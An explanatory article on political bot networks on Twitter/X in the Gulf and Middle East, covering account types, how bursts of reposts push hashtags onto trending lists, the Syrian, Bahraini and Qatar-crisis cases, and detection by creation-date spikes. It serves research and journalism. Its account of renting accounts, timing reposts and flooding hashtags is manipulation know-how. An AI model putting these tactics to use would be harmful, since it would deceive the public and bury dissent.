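# Political bot networks on social media in the Gulf and Middle East, and how researchers identify their topics

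## What a political bot network is and how it raises a topic

A political bot network is a group of social media accounts that pose as ordinary people but are run by one operator, mostly with software, to push a political message. Since about 2011, such networks have worked for and against governments across the Gulf and the wider Middle East, mostly on Twitter, which became X in 2023. Operators usually rely on what researchers call amplification rather than on argument. They repost the same material hundreds or thousands of times within minutes so that a topic looks more popular than it is and real people start to talk about it.

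### Kinds of account

*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) found that writers had used "bot" for search-engine crawlers, hijacked computers, chat programs and even people typing by hand. Any reported percentage of bots therefore depends on the definition used. *Electronic Armies or Cyber Knights?* (Abrahams and Leber, 2021), for instance, counts as "bots" both software accounts and fake accounts that people operate from one centre, so its figures do not measure automation alone.

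The differences are easiest to see on one example. Suppose that a Gulf government doubles the price of petrol, and that the same evening a hashtag praising the decision appears. (The accounts that follow are all invented.)

Nimmo (2018), in *Robot Wars*, a study of Twitter traffic in the Gulf, defines a **bot** in the narrow sense as an account run by a program without human intervention. The account "Noura", for example, joined nine days ago, has a photograph from a stock-image site, and has never written a post of its own, but in one minute it reposts forty messages praising the price rise. Political bots hide that they are automated, though Nimmo notes that many other bots only share things like poems or weather alerts.

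A **sockpuppet** is an account that a person runs while pretending to be someone else. For example, a man in an office writes posts as "Umm Khalid", a widow in Jeddah who says she is glad to pay more for her country, and as nineteen other invented people. Unlike Noura, Umm Khalid can hold a conversation.

"Desert Hawk" belongs to a real student who calls every critic of the price rise a foreign agent until the critic gives up. He is a **troll**, which *#TrollTracker*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, defines as a person who sets out to offend others and derail a discussion. This definition is based on conduct, so Umm Khalid could be a troll too. Many journalists also use the word for any paid sockpuppet.

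A hypothetical engineer, Fahad, writes about football in the evenings and lets an app repost whatever the oil ministry publishes. Researchers call this mix of person and software a **cyborg**, but they haven't agreed on how much automation it takes. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who only schedules posts in advance should count. A newer sense of the word comes from *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026), which describes campaigns in which real people use their own accounts to publish messages that an AI system has written for them on central instruction. In such a campaign, Fahad would get a phone notification with a ready-made post in his own style, and a test for fake accounts would not flag him because his account is genuine.

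Two regional nicknames apply across these categories. Gulf Arabs call pro-government accounts **electronic flies** (*al-dhubab al-iliktruni*). *Saudi Arabia seeks to tame powerful cyber armies* (Chopra, 2020) describes the accounts as belonging to self-styled patriots who defend state policy, often behind a portrait of the ruler. "Son of Najd", an account with the crown prince as its profile picture, is a fly whether a volunteer, an employee or a program runs it, and a critic who calls it one usually cannot know which. Activists gave Saud al-Qahtani, the royal court adviser who directed much of the Saudi effort, the title "minister of flies", according to MERIP's *Regional Authoritarians Target the Twittersphere* (2019). In 2018 two Saudi dissidents, Omar Abdulaziz and the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, discussed raising an army of "bees" to fight the flies.

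Egyptians use the term **electronic committees** (*lijan iliktruniya*) for groups of people who promote a political side together online. "Tarek from Giza" uses his own name and face, has posted little but praise for the president for two years, and takes up each new slogan together with thirty colleagues. *Seminar Users in the Arabic Twitter Sphere* (Darwish, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2017) examined such accounts and found them on both sides of the dispute over President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. Some were open about their role, and one post on a pro-Sisi hashtag described the people behind it as proud electronic committees for their country. The researchers also used BotOrNot, a program that rates how automated an account looks from 0 to 100, on 55 accounts that a person had identified as political promoters in Egypt, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. None scored above 61, and most scored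 low.

### Hashtags, reposts, trends and the API

A **hashtag** is a word or phrase preceded by a # sign. It marks a post as belonging to a subject and lets people find other posts with the same hashtag. Anyone can start one. A **repost** (formerly a "retweet") shares someone else's post with one's own followers in a click or two. Reposting takes less effort than any other way of joining a discussion and is the easiest to automate.

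The **trending list** ranks subjects by how fast their use is rising. X, like Twitter before it, says that the list favours sudden popularity over subjects that people have discussed steadily for days. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, software splits posts into phrases, removes posts from accounts with little credibility (such as new ones with few followers), counts each remaining phrase over several spans of time, and turns the counts into a score. Users can also see a list for a single country or city.

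Two thousand posts in ten minutes may do more to make a hashtag trend than twenty thousand spread over a week. Reaching the trending list should take fewer posts in a small country than in a large one, and it helps if the accounts claim to live there. DFRLab found a Mexican botnet whose accounts all gave as their location the state where their candidates were running. The credibility filter, at least as X now describes it, also gives operators a reason to keep older accounts.

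Researchers saw all this through the **API** (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. Darwish and colleagues used it to collect 417 million Arabic posts in 56 days. Abrahams and Leber used the free version, which reached back only about ten days, so they had to notice a hashtag while it was still trending. The API returned public material (posts, times and account details), but not the internet addresses or sign-in emails that a company can use to link accounts to one another.

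Facebook gave outsiders so little access to its data that virtually all studies of bots were studies of Twitter, Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote in 2018. Yet Facebook was the more popular platform in Egypt, Lebanon and Iraq, according to MERIP, so research on bots in those countries mostly covers the less popular platform.

Twitter moved to end free API access in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 the company, now called X, replaced its flat-rate plans of $200 and $5,000 with usage-based billing, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan...* (Duong, 2026). X now charges half a US cent for each post a researcher reads. At that rate, Darwish and colleagues' collection would cost about $2.1 million. It would also take more than eleven years, because X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month and requires an enterprise plan for more.

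### From a seed post to a news story

An operator first has to open or rent accounts. Opening them in bulk leaves traces, such as names that all end in eight digits. Renting is quick and cheap. DFRLab found a Russian seller offering a thousand reposts for $1.97. Rented networks tend to be recognizable by their mix of languages and advertisements, because the same accounts promote whatever the last customer paid for. A network built for local politics instead posts in one language, under plausible local names.

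The seed post comes next and carries the message and the hashtag. It may come from a prominent person or an obscure account. In August 2017, an account with twelve posts and 76 followers attacked the American news outlet ProPublica, and its post drew more than 23,000 reposts and likes. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* treats this kind of mismatch as a sign of a botnet. The reposts arrive in a burst, often within seconds, and if the burst is large enough, the hashtag enters the trending list.

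Once a hashtag is on the trending list, people do much of the spreading themselves. Those who see it there join in, whether to agree or object, and each of them adds to the count. Some networks also draw people in directly. One that DFRLab found before an election in Malaysia had 22,000 bots, each of which tagged between 13 and 16 real users. Journalists also watch the lists for stories. *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* (Jones and Abrahams, 2018) describes how, during the 2017 blockade of Qatar, BBC Trending, a programme about popular subjects online, passed on a false report that Qatar had cut its soldiers' pay.

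Networks use these methods for three purposes. The simplest is to **promote a message**, such as a slogan or an official's post, so that more people see it.

Bot networks can also **drown a message out**. The operator fills a hashtag that opponents already use with irrelevant or hostile posts, so that readers who search for it find those instead. MERIP describes an anti-police hashtag in Mexico that somebody flooded with strings of meaningless symbols, repeatedly forcing the protesters to switch hashtags. Al-Bab's *Middle East cyber wars* reports that pro-Saudi bots spammed the hashtag about Khashoggi in October 2019, a year after Saudi agents killed him.

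The last job of a bot network is to **fake agreement**. Abrahams and Leber explain why this appeals to authoritarian governments in particular. People under such governments often praise them in public and criticise them in private, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Each critic may therefore think they are alone. Likes and reposts can undermine this habit by showing critics how many others share their complaint. A few thousand fake supporters make the government look popular instead, and the critic concludes that other people really are content.

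### Why Twitter mattered in the Gulf

During the 2011 uprisings, protesters gathered around hashtags such as "The People Want the Downfall of the Regime". The Gulf monarchies took note, and they had more reason than most governments to care about Twitter. News outlets in the region generally answer to the state, and MERIP describes political talk as hazardous at work, in a coffee shop and even at home. Twitter, however, did not require users to give their real names. By 2019 it had an estimated 9.9 million users in Saudi Arabia, and one Saudi citizen compared it to a parliament.

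The Gulf governments also could not delete posts they disliked. China can order Weibo, a Chinese company, to remove posts and identify who wrote them, but Twitter's staff was in San Francisco. In Abrahams and Leber's view, this left the Gulf governments with two options, flooding the conversation or frightening the people in it.

The second needed only laws and police. Most governments on both shores of the Gulf block platforms or have cybercrime laws vague enough to cover almost any criticism. Freedom House's 2025 assessment, *Saudi Arabia*, gives the kingdom 25 out of 100 for internet freedom and 0 out of 4 on self-censorship. It reports that a British man was sentenced to ten years over a post he had already deleted, and a cartoonist to 23 years.

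Foreign ownership of a platform has lately protected critics less. From 13 July 2026, X made at least 65 accounts of human rights groups, academics and exiled activists unavailable inside Saudi Arabia at the authorities' request, according to ALQST's *X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts* (2026). ALQST, a Saudi rights group in exile, is among those blocked. A government that can have a critic's account hidden has less need to drown it out with bots, though hiding accounts does not generate fake praise.

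### The 144-posts rule and where it fails

The best-known rule for spotting bots by eye is DFRLab's "Three A's" of activity, anonymity and amplification. An account is probably a bot if it averages more than 144 posts a day (one every five minutes for twelve hours), gives no verifiable personal information, and publishes only reposts and shared links. One pro-Kremlin account that DFRLab examined had averaged 705 posts a day for nine months, and 195 of its latest 200 posts were reposts.

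The posting rate that marks an account as a possible bot is a convention. DFRLab considers 72 posts a day suspicious, while the Oxford Internet Institute's propaganda researchers set the threshold at 50, according to *Spotting bots, cyborgs and inauthentic activity*, a guide for journalists. DFRLab also warns that no single sign is enough to identify a bot, and that an account can behave like a bot one month and like a person the next.

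In the Gulf, a real person can show all three signs of a bot for ordinary reasons. A schoolteacher in Riyadh who follows politics closely might leave out her name and use a picture of a falcon. She might repost well-known accounts because somebody else's words feel safer than her own. Because she cannot discuss the news in the staff room, she might be on her phone until two in the morning on the night of a crisis. Abrahams and Leber make this argument and conclude that judging Middle Eastern accounts one at a time may produce many false positives. The BBC has reported that many Saudis keep their accounts anonymous for safety, which supports the premise.

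Real people's accounts can be partly automated. Darwish and colleagues found that many users subscribe to services that post religious texts on their behalf, and had to remove those posts before their analysis.

The 144-posts-a-day rule also misses accounts it should catch, such as those in a botnet where every account reposts the seed post once and then goes quiet. Umm Khalid writes her own posts, and Tarek gives his name. Programs that learn to recognise bots have the same difficulty, because they train on examples that people have labelled, and Gorwa and Guilbeault note that people are not very good at telling bots from humans.

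Abrahams and Leber prefer to look for groups of accounts that act together in ways unlikely to happen by chance, such as an unusually large number that joined on the same day. A real schoolteacher may post all night with a falcon as her profile picture, but she is unlikely to have joined on the same day as a hundred other people using the same hashtag.

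## Flooding a country's hashtag: Syria in 2011 and 2012, Bahrain in 2016

The Syrian uprising began in March 2011, and many people abroad followed it through the hashtag #Syria. The Syrian blogger Anas Qtiesh described what they were complaining about by April in Global Voices' *Spam Bots Flooding Twitter to Drown Info About #Syria Protests* (2011). New accounts, most without a profile picture, insulted and threatened anyone who wrote favorably about the protests. Users believed that Syrian intelligence agents were typing the insults by hand. Meanwhile, automated accounts filled the hashtag with football scores and photographs of Syria. Qtiesh thought the automated accounts did more damage than the threats.

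He found seven of these accounts. Two drew on the same stock of photographs and each posted every two minutes. Two more posted random Syrian football league results from the 2003–04 season onwards, and a fifth linked to episodes of Syrian sitcoms. Only two dealt with the uprising. @DNNUpdates repeated pro-government reports of armed gangs every three minutes, and @MBKing13 sent threats to a set list of users every five minutes, day and night. At their posting rates, the seven accounts together produced about three posts a minute.

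Nobody had removed the protesters' posts, but the flood still mattered because journalists and other observers had come to rely on Twitter's search function to learn about a subject, as Jillian York explained in Global Voices' *Twitter Spambots* (2011).

The main clue to an operator was the marketing page of Eghna, a software firm based in Bahrain that offered "political campaign solutions". The page listed one of the photograph accounts, @TheLovelySyria, as a success story and credited it with building a community of people who loved Syria. Qtiesh looked for the community's website and found an empty login page. He thought the Syrian government was likely behind the flood. Eghna replied in the comments that it had never worked for the Syrian government, that real people ran the two photograph accounts, and that it had nothing to do with many of the others. Global Voices answered that it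 had made no claim about a government contract. The firm's software is linked to the photograph accounts, but nothing shows who wanted the photographs there or why.

By 19 April Twitter had stopped showing the accounts' posts to people who searched for #Syria, though it left the accounts open. In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta later compared a Syrian flood with four others from 2011 and 2012, two in China and one each in Russia and Mexico. The spam differed so much between incidents that they could generalize little about it. In all five, though, someone had registered the accounts in blocks and used software to generate the usernames.

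### The Syrian botnet of 2012

A much larger network was active on #Syria for most of 2012. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016) reconstructed it in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, although they had not set out to study bots. From April 2012 they collected between 150,000 and 500,000 posts a day that mentioned Syria or one of five Syrian cities, in Arabic or English. They wanted to see who reposted whom around events such as the Houla massacre of May 2012, and the same clusters of accounts kept appearing.

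They picked 20 of the busiest accounts in those clusters. Twitter had suspended 17 of them, and all 17 had stopped posting at the same moment, at about 6:30 a.m. UTC on 20 November 2012. In their last posts, all 17 had reposted one news-aggregating account, which the researchers call GB1. They then followed the repost links back in time and found 130 accounts. This method finds accounts that repost one another, so it would miss any that the same operator ran separately.

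Most of the 130 accounts were what Abokhodair and colleagues call core bots. A typical core bot posted about 1,640 times a week, or once every six minutes around the clock. Nearly half of its posts were reposts from within the network, and it almost never reposted anyone else. GB1 wrote more than 2,100 original posts a week, reposted almost nothing, and supplied the other core bots with material. Fifteen accounts on the edge of the network posted only about 11 times a week and seldom reposted the others. The researchers suspect that these belonged to real people who had reposted a bot without realizing it was one.

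The network grew slowly, starting with two active core bots in its first week. Over the first eleven weeks 43 accounts appeared and disappeared, typically lasting two weeks, and Abokhodair and colleagues guess that the operators were testing prototypes. After GB1 appeared in week 14, accounts lasted longer and posted more. In week 20 every core bot stopped posting and later resumed, while the 15 edge accounts carried on as usual, which strongly suggests that one person or program controlled the core. By week 28 there were 64 active core bots, each posting about once every 1.8 minutes. Twitter suspended them five weeks later. The researchers count 35 weeks of activity, though they also date the suspension to week 33. They suggest that the network may have lasted so long because it posted in Arabic.

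To find out what the bots posted about, the researchers read about 3,000 posts. A native Arabic speaker went through a hundred or so from the botnet and drafted a list of categories, which the team then revised against posts by ordinary users. They took random samples from the botnet, from other people posting in Arabic and from people posting in English, left out reposts, and assigned each post to one category. Their counts, with the smaller categories combined, come to this:

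| Category | Botnet (1,022 posts) | Other users, Arabic (1,026 posts) | Other users, English (1,000 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the war | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Syria or other countries, but not the war | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| First-hand testimony | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Everything else | 1.9% | 10.6% | 6.4% |

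The botnet's posts didn't read much like those of ordinary Arabic users, who mostly gave opinions, many of them prayers for the victims or curses on President Bashar al-Assad. Some ordinary users also described their own experiences. The bots mostly posted headlines, and they often called the rebels terrorists. Many of their news posts linked to one of three websites connected to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, while ordinary users linked to a wide range of outlets, including Al Jazeera and the BBC.

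The botnet differed most from other Arabic users in its posts unrelated to the war, which made up about 32% of its sample against 3% of theirs. About 59% of these posts concerned foreign countries, such as a report that Hurricane Sandy was 380 miles from New York or a story about the BBC and Jimmy Savile's sexual abuse, all tagged #Syria. Abokhodair and colleagues call this misdirection, after the magician's trick of making the audience look elsewhere. The remaining 41% was harmless Syrian news, such as 13,500 new jobs for young people or a plan to produce 25 short films. The researchers call this smoke screening, because the volume of dull domestic news hides the war. Both kinds of post probably had much the same effect on someone searching #Syria for news of Homs.

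One person coded every Arabic post because the team could not find a second fluent Arabic speaker, so the team could check agreement between two readers only on 120 English posts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.64 overall. It was only 0.49 for posts unrelated to the war, the category on which the finding about diversion depends. Still, the same person coded both Arabic samples, and the gap between 32% and 3% is too large to be explained by one reader's habits.

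A bigger problem is that the researchers concluded the network seemed mostly interested in flooding the hashtags with topics other than the war, but by their own count, just over half of its original posts were war news told from the government's side. The botnet was unusual because it used diversion, even though most of its activity was not diversion.

They also measured how far the posts travelled by listing the 100 most reposted posts on Syria each week. The botnet had no posts on the list in the first third of its life. It eventually placed 181 there, mostly through reposts by its own accounts. In week 29, for example, one post reached fourth place with 1,041 reposts from the network. Real people had reposted only 15 of the 181, and the ones they shared most were opinions, which the bots rarely posted. One linked to a political cartoon about Arab attitudes to the uprisings in Syria and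 Bahrain, and 237 apparently human accounts reposted it, along with 1,043 bots.

### Identical posts about Isa Qasim

The #bahrain hashtag had attracted abuse since the country's 2011 uprising. York thought at the time that individuals were behind most of it, but that the Syrian propaganda was probably state-sponsored in some way. In 2016, automated posts flooded #bahrain, as they had Syria's hashtag.

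In June 2016 Bahrain's Sunni rulers stripped Isa Qasim, one of the country's most prominent Shia clerics, of his citizenship. Protests followed in Diraz, the village where he was born, and the research group Bahrain Watch found that the authorities were imposing internet curfews there. On 21 June Marc Owen Jones, a member of the group, searched for the cleric's name on Twitter. In *Automated sectarianism and pro-Saudi propaganda on Twitter*, Jones reports that the search returned 628 posts, 219 of them identically worded. The identical posts called Qasim a "#Shiite #terrorist" who was telling followers to annihilate Bahrain's security forces. None was a repost, so each looked like the independent view of a different Arab man.

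Jones sent his findings to Twitter, which announced the same day that it had suspended hundreds of accounts, as Whitaker (2016) reported in *Sectarian robots*. Twitter suspended about 1,800 in total. On 22 June Jones collected 12 hours of posts on #bahrain to see what was left. Of the 10,887 posts, 5,556 (51%) still came from accounts he judged to be bots or spammers, and those posts contained only four different texts. Jones said in a 2017 talk, according to notes on the blog snurb.info, that bots often made up about half of the posts on hashtags naming a country or place, such as #iran and #yemen.

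Brian Whitaker, a former *Guardian* journalist who runs the website al-bab, had been wondering why his critical posts about Bahrain dropped out of view so quickly. In *How robots have over-run the #bahrain hashtag on Twitter* (2016), he reported finding 59 new posts on #bahrain in ten minutes, compared with 20 on #egypt, eight on #kuwait and six on #qatar, although Egypt has many times Bahrain's population of 1.4 million. He admitted that the check was not very scientific, but it fits Jones's result.

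### From repeated texts to a network

Real supporters of a cause sometimes copy and paste a slogan, so identical posts are not proof that one operator wrote them. Jones therefore put the posts and the details of the accounts behind them into a spreadsheet, then sorted the columns to see what else the accounts had in common.

Sorting by creation date gave the clearest result. About 101 of the accounts on #bahrain dated from four days in August 2013, and around 200 from five days in June 2014. Accounts created on the same day had also posted about the same number of times, roughly 400 for one batch from February 2014 and about 7,000 for the June 2014 batch. Ordinary people who happen to join Twitter on the same day do not post at the same rate for two years. Jones later made creation dates the main test for bots in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends* (2019), which covers the Qatar crisis.

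Twitter's data also recorded which program had sent each post. Nearly all came from TweetDeck, which lets a user manage many accounts from a single machine. The exception was each account's first post, which was sent through the Twitter website and contained an odd Arabic idiom, such as one meaning roughly that cats love whoever strangles them. Jones checked this on only about ten accounts, but it suggests that a person opened each account by hand, posted something harmless, and then used TweetDeck for the rest.

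Whitaker checked the photographs on the accounts. A Google image search showed that the one used by "Warhan Jamali" was of the Saudi ambassador to Algeria. The account of "Mazher al-Jafali", who appeared to be pious, used a photograph of an Iraqi-born male model living in Vancouver.

Jones was not certain that software was doing the posting. He pointed out that cheap human labour is easy to find in the Gulf, and that a room of employees with TweetDeck could have produced much the same data. People may therefore have sent some of the 5,556 posts in his data by hand. For al-bab's *The automation of hate speech*, Whitaker listed the time of every post that nine of the accounts made on 27 June. The accounts appeared to check for new material about every 23 minutes and to post whatever they had four or five seconds apart. Shortly after ten that morning, five of them had the same gap of just over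 25 minutes. It is difficult to see how employees could have kept up that timing, at least on those nine accounts.

The size of the network is much less certain than the share of posts. Activists who followed #Yemen told Jones they were seeing the same thing, and he found the same patterns in 11,541 posts there in July. He estimated that the network produced at least 10,000 posts a day. He first put the number of accounts in the thousands, then at potentially up to a million, counting dormant accounts that served only as fake followers, but he gave no calculation for the million. In Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's bot army flourishes as Twitter fails to tame the beast*, written around the turn of 2020, he recalled his 2016 estimate as tens of thousands and put the network's size by then at up to 3,700 accounts that were at least partly automated.

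### What the posts said about Shia Muslims and Iran

The texts on #bahrain condemned "terrorist" acts by the Shia opposition in Bahrain and in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province, where many of the kingdom's Shia live. Some used *Rawafid* ("rejectionists"), an insult implying that Shia are not true Muslims. Jones noted that the Islamic State described Shia in the same way. One text advertised a video of a Saudi poet's "strong response" to the Rawafid.

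The posts repeatedly mentioned Iran. Bahrain Mirror's *Marc Owen Jones* (2016) quotes several of them from his blog. One called the Iranian regime a leader in war and in the manufacture of terrorism. Another accused Iran's mullahs of politicising the Hajj, and a third claimed that Persians and "the Majus" (Zoroastrians, here a slur for Iranians) hate the Arabs. Some posts also carried a hashtag for the Islamic State, and Jones thought the operator might be trying to reach that audience too. Together, the posts promoted the narrative that Shia protest in the Arab world is Iranian-backed terrorism.

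The link to Saudi Arabia rested mostly on the content of the posts. Only a minority were sectarian. Most used #Saudi or the names of Saudi regions as hashtags, praised the government and its war in Yemen, and linked to videos from Saudi 24, a conservative satellite news station. Most of the accounts followed Saudi news sites, and the newer ones gave a Saudi town as their location. The Saudi 24 videos are stronger evidence, because an operator can follow any account and enter any town in a profile. Jones and another researcher, Bill Marczak, also found metadata that pointed to Diavolo, a program that automated posting through TweetDeck. The metadata is good evidence of automation, but it does not identify who used the program.

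Suspending the accounts did not stop the network for long. On 30 August 2016, Jones found at least 1,100 accounts on the Saudi hashtag that belonged to the network and had been opened since July. Around the start of 2020, after several more rounds of suspensions, the network was still publishing more than 2,500 posts a day, and about a third of its posts in one week carried the hashtag #Iran.

### Burying a subject and colouring it

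Irrelevant posts, such as football scores on #Syria, make it hard to find posts about the subject. The hostile posts about Isa Qasim are on topic, but they all take the same side, so the reader comes away thinking that Bahrainis, or Sunnis in general, are glad to see the cleric punished.

Burying a hashtag in irrelevant posts is much easier to spot than filling it with hostile ones. Anyone who reads ten posts can see that match results from 2004 do not belong in a discussion of an uprising, and users were reporting the #Syria accounts as spam days before Qtiesh wrote about them. A hostile post about a Shia cleric looks like a real person's opinion, and many such posts were. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, had described a rise in sectarian language online the year before. Jones needed the repeated wording and the account data to find the network, because he could not have identified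 it from the subject of its posts.

The same network can both slant a discussion and drown it out. The Syrian botnet of 2012 slanted discussion of the war with its news posts and drowned it out with its other posts. In July 2016, Saudi Twitter users used a hashtag about the kingdom's aid to Egypt to ask why it was sending money abroad while unemployment at home was high. Whitaker (2016), in *How Twitter robots spam critics of Saudi Arabia & Shiite Muslims*, reports that Jones then collected 11,847 posts from two hours and judged that about 90% of them came from bots. The bots repeated 30 texts, one of which was posted from 799 accounts, and often linked to unrelated videos.

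The network was still switching between the two tactics around 2020. On the Khashoggi hashtag in October 2019, it posted videos promoting Saudi businesses. After a Saudi recruit killed three US service members in Florida, it filled #floridashooting with messages about Saudi support for fighting terrorism. This may be because the killing of Khashoggi was hard to present favorably, whereas the network could respond to the Florida attack with a pro-Saudi message.

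Colouring also buries other posts through volume. On 22 June 2016, half the posts on #bahrain carried one of the same four texts. Jones mapped the interactions on the hashtag that day and found a core of people talking to one another, surrounded by a ring of accounts that talked to nobody. He described the ring as a shield around the real debate.

### Who gave the orders

Abokhodair and colleagues do not say who ran the Syrian botnet. Its posts favoured the government and linked to sites connected with the state news agency, and its core accounts stopped and started together. A government office could have run it, but so could a contractor or a few loyal volunteers with some programming skill, and the public data would look the same in each case.

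Whitaker suspected that a government agency or a rich individual "with an axe to grind" was behind the Bahrain accounts, because somebody had to write the software, keep the accounts running and watch Twitter constantly to decide which hashtags to attack. The argument is reasonable but not strong. If Diavolo did most of the scheduling, one or two people might have managed the rest, and a television station might pay for such a service just to get its videos watched.

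Jones thought it logical to infer that an organisation inside Saudi Arabia ran the network, "with or without government approval". He left open whether the operation belonged to a state, a public relations company or a wealthy individual. Sign-in records might have helped identify the operator, but Twitter held those, and it told Jones it had suspended the 1,800 accounts for spam-like activity. When he returned to the network more than three years later, he could describe its software, the hashtags it used most and the months in which its accounts had opened, but he still did not name an operator.

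## The Qatar crisis of 2017 and 2018

At 12:13 a.m. on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency published a story quoting a speech attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. In it, he appeared to praise Hamas, Hezbollah and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that several neighbouring governments consider terrorist, and to warn against hostility to Iran. The story soon disappeared from the site. Qatar said hackers had planted it and the emir had never given the speech. No footage of him giving it has emerged.

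Within minutes, the Saudi- and Emirati-owned television networks Al Arabiya and Sky News Arabia were reporting the quotes and accusing Qatar of funding extremists, according to the BBC's *The online war between Qatar and Saudi Arabia*. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Egypt and five other governments cut ties with Qatar. They expelled Qatari citizens, closed Qatar's only land border, shut their airspace and halted trade. Later that month the four leading states gave Qatar ten days to meet 13 demands, including closing Al Jazeera, its main television channel, and reducing its ties with Iran.

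US intelligence officials said that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the hacking plan on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or hired someone else, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. Anwar Gargash, the UAE's foreign affairs minister, denied the story, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). Qatar's own investigators concluded that the hackers had installed their file in April and used it a month later, according to Al-Bab's *Robots and Russians* (2017).

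The Twitter campaign against Qatar also began before the quotes appeared. The hashtag "Qatar is the bankroller of terror" was trending three or four days earlier. Jones collected about 15,000 posts that used it and judged that about 1,500 of the accounts that posted them were bots.

### Sorting accounts by opening date

Jones looked for bots in the Qatar crisis mainly by checking when accounts were created, which had helped him find the #bahrain network in 2016. New accounts have few followers, so they can push a hashtag onto the trending list only by posting together in large numbers. Operators therefore need many accounts and usually create them in batches.

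Jones started from hashtags that had trended in Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or the UAE and that attacked a person or an institution. He also sampled the plain word "Qatar". He collected thousands of posts quickly through Twitter's API, before anyone could delete them, and counted how many of the accounts behind them were created in each month or on each day. If the people using a hashtag only share an interest, their accounts' creation dates should be scattered over many years. A bot network shows up as a creation-date spike, an improbable number of accounts created on one day or in one month.

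A spike is a reason to look more closely, so Jones compared the accounts in it. He checked which software they posted from, how many followers they had, whether they posted matching text, how generic their profiles were and whether they ever interacted with anyone. The more they had in common, the more likely it was that one operator ran them.

Lawrence Alexander used account opening dates before Jones did. In Global Voices' *The Curious Chronology of Russian Twitter Bots* (2015), he plotted them for groups of Russian bots and found that many accounts had opened on the same day, sometimes within hours of one another. His random sample of ordinary accounts showed little except Twitter's growth. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later gave the method independent support. Among accounts that posted about the 2020 US election, they found more than a hundred bursts of account creation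 over ten years. Accounts from those bursts were more likely than others to be bots, and tended to use similar hashtags and agree with one another on divisive issues.

### Two standard deviations above the mean

Jones judged his 2017 spikes from graphs. Abrahams and Leber later wrote a rule for what counts as a spike. For each day, they count how many of the accounts on a hashtag opened that day. They compare this with the previous 30 days, and flag the day if its count is more than two standard deviations above the mean for those 30 days. (The standard deviation measures how far the daily counts typically lie from their mean.)

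Suppose that, of the accounts on a hashtag, two opened on each of 20 days in the past month and five on each of the other ten. The mean is (20 × 2 + 10 × 5) ÷ 30, or 3 accounts a day. The squared distance from the mean is 1 on the 20 quiet days and 4 on the ten busier ones, which averages 2, so the standard deviation is √2, about 1.4. The threshold is 3 + 2 × 1.4, or about 5.8. The rule would flag 100 accounts that opened on the next day, but it would also flag six, which could easily open on the same day by chance.

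This is why Abrahams and Leber treat the number of accounts from flagged days as an upper limit on the number of bots. They use a moving window because Twitter grew faster in some periods than in others, and a single threshold for all years could make a whole month of heavy sign-ups look suspicious. But once those 100 accounts are part of the previous 30 days, the threshold for the following day rises to about 41, so a second batch of 40 would not be flagged. They also calculate a threshold over the whole life of the sample, which would normally catch the second batch.

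The researchers then checked the accounts much as Jones did. On one Saudi hashtag in May 2018, 133 accounts had been created on the same day. Of these, 127 posted through Twitter's website, the source of only 6.4% of all posts on the hashtag, and did nothing but repost two messages by one user. Abrahams and Leber counted the 127 as bots and left out the other six.

In a separate study, Abrahams and Jones trained software on accounts that people had labelled in this way, and the software found 95% to 100% of the labelled bots. This shows that the labels are consistent enough for a program to learn, but not that they are correct.

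### What the samples contained

The article uses nine samples. The figures are approximate, and the count for the "channel of pigs" hashtag comes from Jones's discussion of that hashtag rather than from his list of samples.

| Hashtag or search word | Date | Posts | Accounts judged to be bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar is the bankroller of terror | 20 May 2017 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| "Qatar" | 27 May 2017 | 29,444 | 5,000 |
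| Al Jazeera insults King Salman | 28 May 2017 | 33,000 | 4,375 |
| Qatarael and its treachery | 29 May 2017 | 15,712 | 2,000 |
| We demand the closing of the channel of pigs | 23 June 2017 | 8,107 | 2,831 |
| Reduction in benefits to Qatari soldiers | 7 July 2017 | 22,627 | 5,000 |
| Leave Tamim | 22 August 2017 | 11,054 | 2,100 |
| "Qatar" | 1 January 2018 | 9,786 | 1,769 |
| Our hearts are with Tamim but not the two Hamads | 12 January 2018 | 2,050 | 1,050 |

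Jones picked the hashtags because they showed a lot of bot activity, so they do not represent Gulf Twitter as a whole. Abrahams and Leber argued in 2021 that most of the region's large hashtags had few bots. The samples for the word "Qatar" are more useful for a general estimate because they included anyone who mentioned the country in Arabic. Jones and Abrahams estimated that bots wrote 17% of the posts in such a sample around the start of the crisis and 29% by May 2018.

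In the sample of 27 May, three days after the hack, an average of about 318 accounts were created in each month between March 2012 and March 2017. In May 2017, 3,470 were created, about eleven times as many. Some of these probably belonged to real people who joined Twitter to follow news of the crisis. But most of the accounts posted through Twitter's website, talked to nobody, had similar numbers of followers and used generic, badly formatted pictures.

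Turki Al-Sheikh, an adviser to the Saudi royal court, belongs to a family descended from the 18th-century cleric Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab. The family objected to Qatar naming its Grand Mosque after the cleric, and Al-Sheikh posted that he hoped Qatar would respond to its demands. His post accounted for 2,116 of the 29,444 posts in the sample. Bots made about 1,600 of those reposts, and 1,087 of the accounts that reposted it were created in May 2017. It is difficult to believe that a thousand people joined Twitter that month and all chose to repost the same message.

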